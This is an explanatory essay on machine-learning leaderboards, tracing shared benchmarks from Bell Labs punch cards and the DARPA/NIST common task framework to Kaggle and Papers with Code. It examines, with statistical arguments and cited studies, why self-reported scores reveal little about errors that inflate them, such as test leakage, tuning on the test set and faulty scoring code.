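# Leaderboard-Driven Research and Whether Benchmark Scores Can Replace Checking the Code

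## What is a leaderboard, and how did its scores come to be trusted?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers mostly judge the quality of their systems by competition. They agree on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule, run their systems on it, and rank the results in a public table called a leaderboard. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces this practice from its early use in funding decisions to its current place as the field's main method of evaluation. Researchers now justify a new method largely by beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark, a norm that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls the "iron rule" of machine learning.

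A leaderboard score ranks a system against its rivals. Many people also take it as evidence that the work behind it, including the code, is sound, although few of them have read or rerun that code. The people who ran the first official contests had better grounds for this trust than readers of today's leaderboards usually have.

### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well programs can name the animal in a photograph. Its staff collect 60,000 pictures of ten kinds of animal and label each with the correct name. They publish 50,000 as training data, which any program can learn from. The other 10,000 are the test set, which entrants use only to measure performance. The staff also choose a metric, which is a way to score a program's answers. They choose accuracy, the share of test pictures that the program names correctly. After a year, the table of scores looks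 like this.

| Rank | Entrant | Method | Correct out of 10,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team C | Large neural network, new training recipe | 9,420 | 94.2% |
| 2 | Team B | Large neural network | 9,310 | 93.1% |
| 3 | Team A | Small neural network | 9,130 | 91.3% |
| 4 | The laboratory | Copy the name of the most similar training picture | 6,200 | 62.0% |

The laboratory's own entry is the baseline, the simpler or older method against which people compare new ones. Random guessing would score about 10%, so even the baseline has learned something, and newer methods have raised accuracy from 62.0% to 94.2%. Team C holds the state of the art, meaning the best score so far. If a Team D now publishes a paper with an accuracy of 94.5%, it is making a state-of-the-art claim based on getting thirty more pictures right out of ten thousand.

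Margins like that are realistic. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used for years to test new methods, also has 10,000 test images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, which leaves about thirteen mistakes.

The table doesn't show who calculated Team D's score. If Team D did, the score is self-reported. It depends on both the classifier and the scoring code, the program that loads the test pictures, passes them to the classifier, compares its answers with the correct names and calculates the score. Like any program, the scoring code can contain mistakes.

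An outsider who doubts the 94.5% can check it in four ways. In third-party scoring, someone outside Team D computes the score, usually on pictures the team has not seen. The team hands over its answers or its program, and the outsider marks them without needing to read any code. Re-execution means running Team D's own code again to see whether it produces 94.5%. This will expose a misprinted figure or a lucky run, but a fault in the code will usually produce the same wrong number again. Reimplementation means writing new code from the paper's description of the method and comparing the results. The new code probably won't repeat mistakes in Team D's code, so a large gap may point to such a mistake, though it can also mean that the description left out a step or that the outsider made an error. Code inspection means reading the code to see whether it does what the team claims. Any of these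 counts as independent verification if someone other than the authors does it.

### Punch cards and mad inventors

The oldest shared test set was used to check a published method by reimplementing it, and the method scored far lower than its creators had reported. In the late 1950s, several American laboratories had programs that read handwritten characters, but each program had been tested only by its creators. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, says that Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method on hand-printed characters, but that Highleyman and Kamentsky got 19.6% when they reimplemented it and ran it on their own cards.

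Those two figures alone do not show where the fault lay, because both the characters and the code were different. But the episode showed the need for common data, and Highleyman offered to post the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and shipping. He called them an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Bledsoe then trained his program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on the remaining ten, which Orr and Kang think is the first documented split between training and test data. The field now had a common test, but each laboratory still scored its own results.

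Research on speech recognition and machine translation fared worse in the 1960s. John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor, chaired a committee that reported on machine translation in 1966. The report was polite, but American funders took it as criticism and stopped paying for the subject for more than twenty years. In a harsher letter about speech recognition in 1969, Pierce wrote that most people in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He said they built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failures. He wrote, "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Pierce also suspected salesmanship, and wrote of "deceit" and "glamor" in the pursuit of funding.

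In his lecture slides *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015), the University of Pennsylvania linguist Mark Liberman describes this history as a credibility crisis. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried again with a speech program from 1972 to 1975, then judged it a failure and ended it. By Liberman's account, the United States funded no research in speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986.

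### A referee who did not read code

In 1985 Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, had an idea for starting again that addressed each of Pierce's complaints. Every team would work on the same task with the same data, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, would do the scoring. Before any research began, NIST published a detailed task definition and an evaluation plan that it had worked out with the researchers. It also wrote the automatic scoring software and released it to everyone. The teams received training data and a practice test at the outset, but NIST withheld the real evaluation data until the day of the test.

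On that day each team ran its system on recordings it had never heard and sent back the transcripts, which the scoring program compared with the correct text. Because NIST chose the recordings, withheld the answers and did the scoring, a team could not pick easy recordings, tune its system to the answers or miscalculate its score. These protections did not require anyone at NIST to understand how a system worked. Researchers later called this combination of shared data, a fixed metric, competing entrants and a neutral referee the common task framework. In an abstract for the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman dated DARPA's use of it to 1987 and said that it began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

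In addition to the outside scoring, Wayne's rules required participants to reveal their methods to DARPA and to one another when they presented their results. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, points out in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that some DARPA challenges let contestants keep their code and working methods confidential, so the others learned who had won but not necessarily why. He gives the biometric contests as an example, while Liberman is describing speech and language, so both accounts may well be right.

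Neither side welcomed the plan. Skeptics in Pierce's camp repeated that "you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure", and researchers compared the tests to being back in first grade. The plan worked anyway, and Liberman gives several reasons. Funders could pay for research again because they could see progress from year to year. The scoring was automatic and its code was public, so researchers could also use it in private, and people who had objected to a test twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. The shared methods and results then became valuable enough that some groups took part without DARPA money. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, agree that no other kind of program could have won American funding at the time.

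Liberman illustrates the change with two conferences. At a 1983 meeting on applied language processing, none of the 34 presentations used a published data set or a formal metric. At the main computational linguistics conference of 2010, all 274 used both.

The tests also changed which ideas succeeded. John Pavlus writes in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) that DARPA's first speech benchmark showed the AI methods of 1987 failing to beat "dumb" statistical ones, and that this result helped bring on an AI winter, a long period of little interest and funding. Liberman, by contrast, describes money returning to speech research. The benchmark probably had both effects, since it exposed the weakness of systems built on hand-written knowledge and favored the statistical approach that grew into machine learning.

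Orr and Kang write that before the framework, a funder had to rely on the engineers' word that the work was on track. Afterwards, the funder could rely on a score from a neutral office, and someone with no technical training could read it. The score deserved that trust because of how NIST produced it.

### Netflix, ImageNet and Papers with Code

The Netflix Prize drew public attention to such contests. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-by-post rental company, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. It released 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers and set aside about three million more for testing. Entrants could see part of the test data, but Netflix kept the rest private so that nobody could tailor a program to it. A public leaderboard showed each team's accuracy and the time of its latest submission,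 and entrants kept refreshing the page in the contest's last hours. About 40,000 teams formed. In June 2009 a group led by AT&T researchers reached the 10% target with a blend of 104 algorithms.

Netflix never put the winning system into service. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of building it, and by then the company was moving to streaming, where it could see what customers did instead of asking for ratings. Nobody had reason to doubt the score, which a referee had computed on hidden data, but it was a poor guide to whether the code was worth having.

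Kaggle, a Google-owned platform, made the format routine. By December 2023 it had hosted more than 600 competitions. One of them, which asked entrants to distinguish students' essays from machine-written ones, had drawn 2,516 teams and over 38,900 entries. Kaggle withholds the answers to the final test data and does the scoring itself, as Netflix did.

With ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, referee scoring and self-scoring began to run side by side. Its creators held a yearly contest on it from 2010. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries so clearly that much of the field switched to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. The organizers acted as referees, withholding the labels of the test pictures and scoring the entries. But they also released a validation set of 50,000 labeled pictures, and researchers who wrote papers outside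 the contest mostly scored their own systems on those.

Papers with Code collected the scores that such papers reported. For each combination of task, data set and metric, the site showed who held the top score and linked to the code. One of its creators, Robert Stojnic, counted 1,500 leaderboards and over 1,000 tasks in a blog post that Coursera cites. The links made it easier to rerun a result, but no referee checked the tables, and they could be no more reliable than the papers' own numbers.

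Meta, which had acquired the site, shut it down in July 2025. The address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, and a frozen copy of the old records survives, according to *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) by CodeSOTA, which competes for the site's former readers. In June 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, posting as nielz_r, announced a revival in *Reviving Papers with Code*. He explained that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and that for now he alone verifies the results. He can hardly be rerunning all those systems, so he presumably checks that the agents copied the right numbers.

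### From the referee's score to the author's

In Wayne's program, NIST held the test data and computed the scores. For many of the scores that researchers and companies now quote, the test data are public and the authors compute the score themselves. Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that, according to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test sets in a vault, but they put them on the internet for everyone to use. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes with a public test set of 10,000, appears in more than 15,000 papers by Papers with Code's count. That count excludes the many unpublished test runs behind each paper.

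Large companies work the same way. Orr and Kang recount that when Google introduced its Gemini models in 2023, its own team ran them on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the state of the art on 30. One was MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Hardt notes that chief executives now recite MMLU scores to shareholders. The Gemini team acknowledged that some benchmark questions might have been in the models' training text, a problem NIST had ruled out by withholding its recordings.

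In the DARPA program, laboratories could already score their own systems once NIST had published its scoring software, and only the withheld test data separated a practice score from an official one. Publishing the test data as well removed that difference. It also ended the wait for the next official test, which helps people who want to try ten ideas in a week. But a public test set lacks the statistical guarantee of a hidden one. That guarantee holds only while nobody has tuned a system to the answers.

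In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue that the field stretched the common task framework far beyond its purpose. DARPA's tasks were narrow and well defined, but ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tests, came to stand for visual or language understanding in general, and researchers widely treated a top score on them as progress toward that understanding. The objection is to what the tests measure, so it would apply even if NIST scored the entries.

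Some fields still use referees. NIST's *Past Projects* list, updated in August 2026, includes its evaluation of a DARPA program on cross-cultural dialogue that ran from 2022 to 2025. Yvette Graham, writing for the OECD, describes machine translation contests in which teams receive test documents newly gathered from the web that none of them has seen, and large numbers of human assessors judge the output blind. CASP, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has run roughly every two years since 1994, using structures that laboratories have not yet published. These contests take longer than scoring on a public test set, and someone has to keep supplying new data.

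### Why the system worked as well as it did

If authors score their own work on public data, the steady progress of machine learning needs explaining. Donoho attributes it to the field's combination of three practices that other sciences have only partly adopted: sharing data, sharing code that a stranger can rerun exactly, and setting challenges with a fixed metric and a public leaderboard.

Donoho considers what happens when each practice is missing. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, outsiders cannot run the experiment. Without shared code, as in the Netflix Prize, they can see who won but cannot build on the winning method. Without a challenge, they have no defined task and no single number for many people to focus on. Where all three are present, a researcher who hears of a new result can be running it, or a modified version, within minutes. She improves it slightly and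 posts her own code and score, and others start from there. Donoho calls this condition frictionless reproducibility. Under the older custom, authors shared some code and described the rest. People trying to repeat a result kept running into undocumented steps, and experienced researchers distrusted nearly everything from other laboratories.

In this account, people trust scores because they are easy to check. The evidence is mostly that fields with all three practices seem to Donoho to move faster than fields with two. He also holds that without deep learning, the same practices would have advanced some other technique, but he presents this as opinion, and it can't be tested directly.

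One of Donoho's anecdotes suggests a different route to trust. He was working with a biologist when Seurat appeared, a software package for analyzing gene activity in single cells. At an early meeting they wondered whether they could trust it. A few meetings later the biologist, who had since been to a conference where everybody used it, told him that nobody would take their data seriously without it. Donoho attributes the package's spread to its ease of use and attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations". So a method that is easy to re-run can spread through a field whether or not anyone examines it. Donoho warns that a winning entry may be a set of random tweaks that came out ahead by chance, and he relies on review by the community to sort such entries out. How much of that review takes place is an empirical question.

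Hardt agrees with the critics on nearly everything, including that competitors game benchmarks and that test scores give a skewed picture of what a model can do. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and writes that they worked even though they should not have. They worked, he argues, because the rankings of models hold up on new data while the scores do not. Models that do better on CIFAR-10 mostly do better on ImageNet, and the order on ImageNet carries over to many other data sets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures designed to match ImageNet in size and as little else as possible. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, they got the same order. The accuracy figures changed from one data set to the next, even between similar ones. In the invented table, a reader could therefore expect Team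 B to stay ahead of Team A on new animal pictures, but should not expect it to score 93.1% there.

This is good evidence, but only for popular designs, which many people had already used and which the ImageNot researchers trained afresh. A new entry at the top of a leaderboard, whose code only its authors have run, has been through neither, so this evidence is not a reason to skip checking its code.

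Researchers took benchmarks on faith for years and, Hardt writes, "got away with it mostly by sheer luck". He does not expect that luck to last. Companies train language models on huge scrapes of the web, so nobody outside the company knows how much of a test was in a model's training data. Language model leaderboards also average many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones. In October 2026, Hardt told Quanta Magazine that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired.

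## What does a score show about the code that produced it?

Readers usually take Team D's published score of 94.5% in the invented animal contest as support for three claims. The performance claim is that the system would correctly name about 94.5% of the animals in new pictures of the same kind. The description claim is that the system that earned the score was built and trained as the paper describes. The explanation claim is that the paper's new idea put Team D ahead of Team C.

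One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose the paper credits a new way of cropping the training pictures, but a typing error stops the program from cropping anything, and the team also happened to train for twice as long as Team C did. The 94.5% can still be accurate, and anyone who downloads the finished system will get the accuracy they expected. But nobody could tell from the score that the system is not the one in the paper, or that the cropping did nothing.

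### From the raw data to the printed figure

A score passes through five stages before it reaches print, and an error at any of them can push it up or down.

| Stage | An error that raises the score | An error that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the data | Copies of test pictures end up in the training data | Some test pictures carry the wrong name |
| Training | The program trains on the test pictures by mistake | The program pairs training pictures with the wrong names |
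| Choosing a version | The team keeps whichever version does best on the test | The team tries too few settings |
| Scoring | The program skips pictures that the system cannot handle | The program resizes test pictures differently from training pictures |
| Reporting | The team prints the luckiest of several runs | Someone copies the figure for an older version |

Leaks at the splitting stage can be very hard to see. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, drew on more than a decade of contests at Kaggle, where they worked. In one, entrants had to find artificial "alien" signals hidden in radio telescope recordings. The organizers had processed the files in order of their correct answers and had not reset the timestamps, so entrants could work out the answer from a file's date. The program that made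 the artificial signals also used less precise numbers than the telescope data, and this tiny difference was enough to tell the two apart. Kaggle kept the answers secret as usual, but this did not prevent the leaks because the clues were in the test recordings themselves.

Researchers most often break the rules knowingly when they choose which version of a system to use. A team usually trains many versions with different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. It is supposed to compare them on a separate validation set and run only the winner on the test set. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), much well-known code uses the same data to choose a version and to report its score. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, tests the system on the validation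 images at every stage of training and keeps the best version. Most papers report their results on those same images.

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) audited nine set-ups for testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In four of them, they confirmed that the testing pipeline had leaked material it should have kept from the agent, but they did not show that this raised any score. They also wrote a scoring program to detect models that were reproducing known solutions from memory, and checked it against human judgment, which few people who publish a score do with their scoring programs. The program failed the check. For one of the two models, both of the program's hits were false alarms, so the team drew no conclusions from the program's results.

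An error that lowers a baseline's score makes the new method look better. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues wrote their own version of Fisher vectors, the leading image method before deep learning, and it scored 17% below the published figure. They found no public code that reached that figure, and they warned readers not to treat theirs as an exact copy. In a paper comparing a new method with Fisher vectors, the same shortfall would have made the new method's improvement look larger than it was.

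### The case for trusting the number

If every stage goes right, there is a mathematical reason to believe the performance claim without opening the code. Think of each test picture as a random draw from all the pictures of that kind. The system gets each one right or wrong, and the score is the average over n draws. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far such an average is likely to stray from the true value. For any margin ε,

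Pr(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n).

Call the right-hand side d, the risk of being wrong that a reader will accept, and solve for the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/d) / (2n) ).

For 10,000 test pictures and d = 0.05, ln(2/d) is ln 40, or about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0136. So at least 95% of test sets of this size would give a score within about 1.4 percentage points of the system's true accuracy.

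The formula does not depend on the code, the size of the network, who wrote the training program or how many mistakes that program contains. A system that came out of a badly broken program by accident gets the same guarantee as a carefully built one, because the guarantee is about what the finished system does with new pictures. This is a strong argument, and it explains why a referee like NIST could judge systems without reading anybody's code.

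*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) extends the argument to a whole leaderboard. With k systems, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), k times the bound for a single system. For 1,000 entries on the same 10,000 pictures, ln 40 becomes ln 40,000, and the margin grows only from 1.4 points to about 2.3. For a million entries, it would be about 3.0. These are worst-case margins, and near 94% accuracy chance alone moves a single score by less than half a point either way. But Team D leads Team C by only 0.3 points, so the inequality gives good grounds for believing that both systems are right more than nine times in ten, but not that Team D's is better.

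### What breaks when a condition fails

The guarantee holds only if the system has not seen the test answers, the scoring program computes the metric correctly, and the team stopped changing the system before the test.

If the system has seen the answers, the score can be worthless. A program that stores all 10,000 test pictures with their labels gets 100% on the test and about 10% on anything else. Fregonara and colleagues deliberately trained 40 combinations of model and data set on the test data, and every model scored between 98.9% and 100%. Today the risk lies mostly in training data that nobody has checked. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test sets. They propose treating a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. They accept that an outsider would then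 learn little from rerunning an old test, and give up that reproducibility to get a trustworthy score.

A faulty metric is harder to catch because the inequality applies to whatever the scoring program computes. If the program marks blank answers as correct, the inflated score will be as stable as a true one and come out about the same on 10,000 new pictures. Collecting new test data therefore does not expose this kind of error. Someone has to read the scoring program or score the answers with a different one.

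The condition that the team fixed the system in advance fails as soon as the team looks at a score and changes something. From then on, the system depends partly on the test pictures, so they are no longer random draws with respect to it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a widely used textbook, warns that once information from the test set has reached the modeler, "it can never be a true test set again in the strictest ...".

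### Using one test set for years

Repeated use of a test can inflate scores even for an entrant who knows nothing about the subject. Suppose she submits 1,000 lists of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each list scores close to 50%, slightly above or below by luck. She keeps the lists that scored above 50%, reverses every answer in those that scored below it, and submits the majority answer to each question. This last entry will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other. The scores of 1,000 entries fixed in advance could have been off by 2.3 points, but using the feedback raises the error to about 10 points.

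Blum and Hardt attacked a simulated Kaggle leaderboard in a similar way and found that its accuracy fell quickly as submissions accumulated. In theory, the error of such a leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Kaggle limits the harm by restricting how often people can submit and ranking the winners on a private part of the test data. In its 2014 contest to detect Higgs bosons, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public leaderboard score. The team ranked first on that leaderboard and eighth on the private data, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

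In the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, the organizer picks a step size, say one percentage point. When a new entry beats the previous best by more than that step, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old best score, and the entrant learns only that she did not clearly improve. A best score that moves in steps of one point can change only about a hundred times, however many entries arrive. There are therefore relatively few possible histories of feedback, and the argument for entries fixed in advance can cover every system an entrant might build in any of them. The worst-case error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root.

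This protection covers only the best score so far, not the score of every entry. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness that let entrants overfit the Ladder severely when the test sample was small. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the method and proved a better error rate. Hardt's *The reusable holdout* (2015), written for Google Research, describes another approach, in which analysts can query the test data only through a program that adds random noise, so that no single test item affects the answer much.

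Most machine learning researchers used none of this. They kept testing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years with full feedback, which in theory should have badly inflated their scores. To check, Recht and colleagues rebuilt both test sets from the original sources, following the original instructions so closely that two graduate students acted as the paid labelers. They then ran dozens of published systems on the new images, mostly using the original code. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equal to about five years of progress.

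The drop in accuracy did not fit the pattern expected from overfitting. Newer systems had come out of more rounds of tuning on the old pictures, so overfitting should have made them lose the most, but they lost the least. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and the order of the systems hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate pictures. The study reduces the concern about overfitting but raises one about the source of the pictures. The true accuracy in Hoeffding's inequality is accuracy on pictures from exactly the same source, and even a careful copy of that source was different enough to lower accuracy by ten points.

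Also in 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Among the 34 that used plain accuracy, only one showed a clear gap across all its entries, and its organizers confirmed that they had not split the data at random. Two more had notable gaps among their top tenth of entries. One drew its test data from seven people, and the other had a public test set of 90 items. In the other competitions the gaps were usually under one point, although they were larger among the top entries than chance would predict. Sculley and colleagues write that results like these deeply surprised them.

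Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse did so little harm. Blum and Hardt suggested that people who react only to clear improvements over the best earlier result are in effect using the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes part of the effect to the systems being alike, which makes a thousand of them behave more like a few. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) points to tests with many possible answers, where a score reveals less about each answer.

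Two papers from autumn 2026 revise this picture. Fregonara and colleagues tested what happens when people choose settings by test score. They trained 36,000 versions of eight models across five data sets, then picked the best version of each model on each data set, once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points, usually less than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model was picked this way, only 2 of the 40 combinations of model and data set changed rank, and both were near-ties. When one model was picked by test score and its rivals were not, 18 of the 40 moved up. Choosing on the test set is therefore fairly harmless when everyone does it, but it gives a real advantage to anyone who does it alone, and leaderboards seldom record who did. The experiment tried settings at random, so people who study each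 score before choosing the next setting could inflate their results more.

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) challenged the Ladder explanation, which depends on a single ranking where new records are rare. Language model leaderboards usually report several tasks, and users weight them differently, so many entries are the best at something and each gives its developers information about the test. Allouah and Duchi proved that once the number of criteria reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of submissions, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would then require a test ten times as large, compared with about twice as large for a single ranking.

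Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four real language model benchmarks with thousands of automated submissions. When the feedback included task-by-task results, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the leaderboard but not on fresh data in 95% of trials. When the feedback showed only new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. But the reassuring studies from 2019 looked at benchmarks with a single score, so they are weak evidence about today's benchmarks.

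Both studies also had little chance of finding errors in scoring code, because Kaggle computes the scores for its competitions and Recht and colleagues ran well-known systems with published code. Neither study covered self-reported scores from unreleased programs.

### Why a good score is better evidence against some errors than others

Most mistakes in training code make a system worse. Learning depends on many parts of a program working together, so a random change to one of them is more likely to hurt than help. If Team D's program had matched the training pictures with the wrong names, the system would have scored close to 10%. It scored 94.5%, so the program almost certainly doesn't contain that mistake. Reviewers who say the code must be fine because the results are good are reasoning this way, and they are right about mistakes that would have lowered the score.

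This reasoning does not work for errors that raise scores. A leak of test pictures into the training data would make a score of 94.5% more likely, so seeing that score cannot count against a leak. Suppose one program in five has a serious fault that lowers the score, and such a fault makes a result as good as Team D's ten times less likely. After seeing the result, the chance of that fault falls from 20% to about 2%. Now suppose one program in twenty leaks test answers, and a leak makes the result four times more likely. The chance of a leak rises from 5% to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but the chances would move in the same directions with any plausible ones. Competition makes the problem worse because people look hardest at the entries with the highest scores.

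Even among faults that lower scores, a high score is good evidence only against large ones. If a bug lowers Team D's score from 95% to 94.5%, nobody will look for it, because 94.5% is still impressive. A bug can also raise the score. If the missing cropping step would have hurt performance, leaving it out improved the system, and the performance claim would be true even though the description claim was false.

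The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) explains that Wendy Parker, who writes about computer simulation, borrows Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. On this view, a result supports a hypothesis well only if that result would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false. By this standard, a benchmark severely tests whether the training code is badly broken but hardly tests whether answers leaked. Parker wants evaluators to list the typical errors in a kind of work and then check for each one. In machine learning that would mean, for example, searching the training data for copies of test items, or giving the scoring program answers known to be wrong.

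### Verification, validation and the trusted black box

People who build simulations of weather or weapons have faced a similar problem for decades, and they divide it into validation and verification. Validation means checking whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose, mostly by comparing its output with observations. Verification means checking whether the program solves the model's equations correctly. One part of it, code verification, means checking whether the code as written carries out the intended procedure. A test score belongs under validation. Code inspection is a form of code verification, which is needed to support the description claim.

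Validation is easier in machine learning than in simulation. People often simulate things they cannot observe, such as next century's climate, so they have little to compare the output with. Team D had 10,000 labeled pictures to compare its output with. Easier validation may be one reason machine learning has got by with so little verification.

The two halves are not fully separate, however. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that modelers sometimes choose equations partly because they cancel out errors in the method of calculation, and find a working combination by trial and error. Something similar can happen to Team D. If its program contains a bug and the team tunes the learning rate until the results are good, the learning rate it chooses will suit the bug. Another laboratory that follows the paper correctly, with the same learning rate, may then get a worse result, though neither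 score would be wrong.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people are entitled to trust the results of a simulation too complex to examine if the process that produces them is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism, and Durán (2025) extends it to machine learning as an alternative to making algorithms transparent. The view suits benchmarks rather well, because few people understand why a large neural network gives the answers it does, but a long record of correct answers on new cases is still a sensible reason to rely on it.

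But the view depends entirely on which process has the record. Kaggle's scoring has one, since Roelofs and colleagues could compare its public and private results over 120 competitions. With a self-reported score, the process includes the team's own scoring program, which may be a week old and have produced a single number. The philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado raise a related objection to trusting simulations by default. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that trust in experts or their methods does not automatically extend to the tools they build, which need a record of their own. A laboratory's good reputation is a reason to think that its staff are competent, but it is not much evidence about a script that one of them wrote just before a deadline.

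## Why does competition for first place favour faulty code?

A high score is weak evidence that code is free of errors that raise scores. Competition adds to the problem because researchers gain a lot by coming first and very little by discovering that a first place was a mistake. Even if every entrant is honest, a reader who looks only at the highest of many scores will mostly see entries helped by luck or a bug.

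### What a top score earns

Academics are rewarded mainly for publishing. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) says that a state-of-the-art result became a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the leading machine learning conferences. If so, the safest career move is to change the current best system slightly and report a small improvement, with as little effort as possible.

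Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the program managers who brought formal evaluation to DARPA and NIST and researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple. They also used 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018 to estimate how fast papers on five approaches to AI appeared. Work on deep learning grew rapidly in 2013, while work on the other approaches did not grow. They call the result a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop. The paper counts are good evidence that the field narrowed, but they can't show why reviewers accepted one paper and rejected another. For that, Koch and Peterson rely on the interviews and their own reading of the history.

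There is some evidence that reviewers favour papers with record scores. *Advice on Reviewing for EMNLP* (2020), written for a large conference on language processing, told reviewers not to accept a paper just because its results were better, or reject one because they weren't. It admitted that some reviewers at earlier meetings had put too much weight on records. According to The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, the lack of a record is one of the shortcuts overworked reviewers use to justify a low rating. The article cites Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, for the view that a record is neither necessary nor sufficient for a contribution. These sources don't measure how often reviewers use the shortcut, and show only that it was common enough for a conference to warn against it.

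Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, offer an explanation for why record scores are so persuasive to reviewers. Conferences now receive thousands of papers and assign them partly by software, so authors cannot count on a reviewer who knows their subject. They need an argument that any reviewer can follow, such as a higher score. Church and Kordoni use the term SOTA-chasing for papers that report record numbers but add little of lasting value. Their article is an opinion column, and its evidence is insider testimony, drawn from examples and long experience of running conferences.

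Rewards are larger outside universities. Kaggle's contest to spot machine-written essays offered more than $110,000 in prizes. Orr and Kang argue that companies use benchmark results to generate hype and investment, and they cite a headline announcing that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of humans at the "world's toughest exam". Their evidence comes from three historical cases, chosen because each marked a turning point, so it shows how the competitive culture grew but doesn't measure what a record is worth. The organizers of TREC, a long-running series of text-search evaluations at NIST, thought the temptation to boast was strong enough to need a rule, so participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results explicitly. Church and Kordoni report that participants appreciate the principle but still find it hard to follow.

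### What checking earns

Researchers get no comparable reward for finding faults. A researcher who looks for errors behind her own record may spend a month and find nothing, or find one and lose the record. If she checks a rival's code, she may get a correction out of it, which few people will read. Church and Kordoni describe a case in which evaluators of machine translation reported, with warnings, that programs had matched human translators. Other researchers later reassessed the result, but people in the field mostly remembered the headline.

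Reviewers are the obvious people to check the code, but they have little reason to spend long on it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, rewards outstanding reviewers with a place on a public list, a sticker for their conference badge and the chance of free online attendance. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, describe reviewing as a poorly defined task that forces people to compare unlike papers. They think several reforms are promising, but that the hard part is creating incentives to carry them out.

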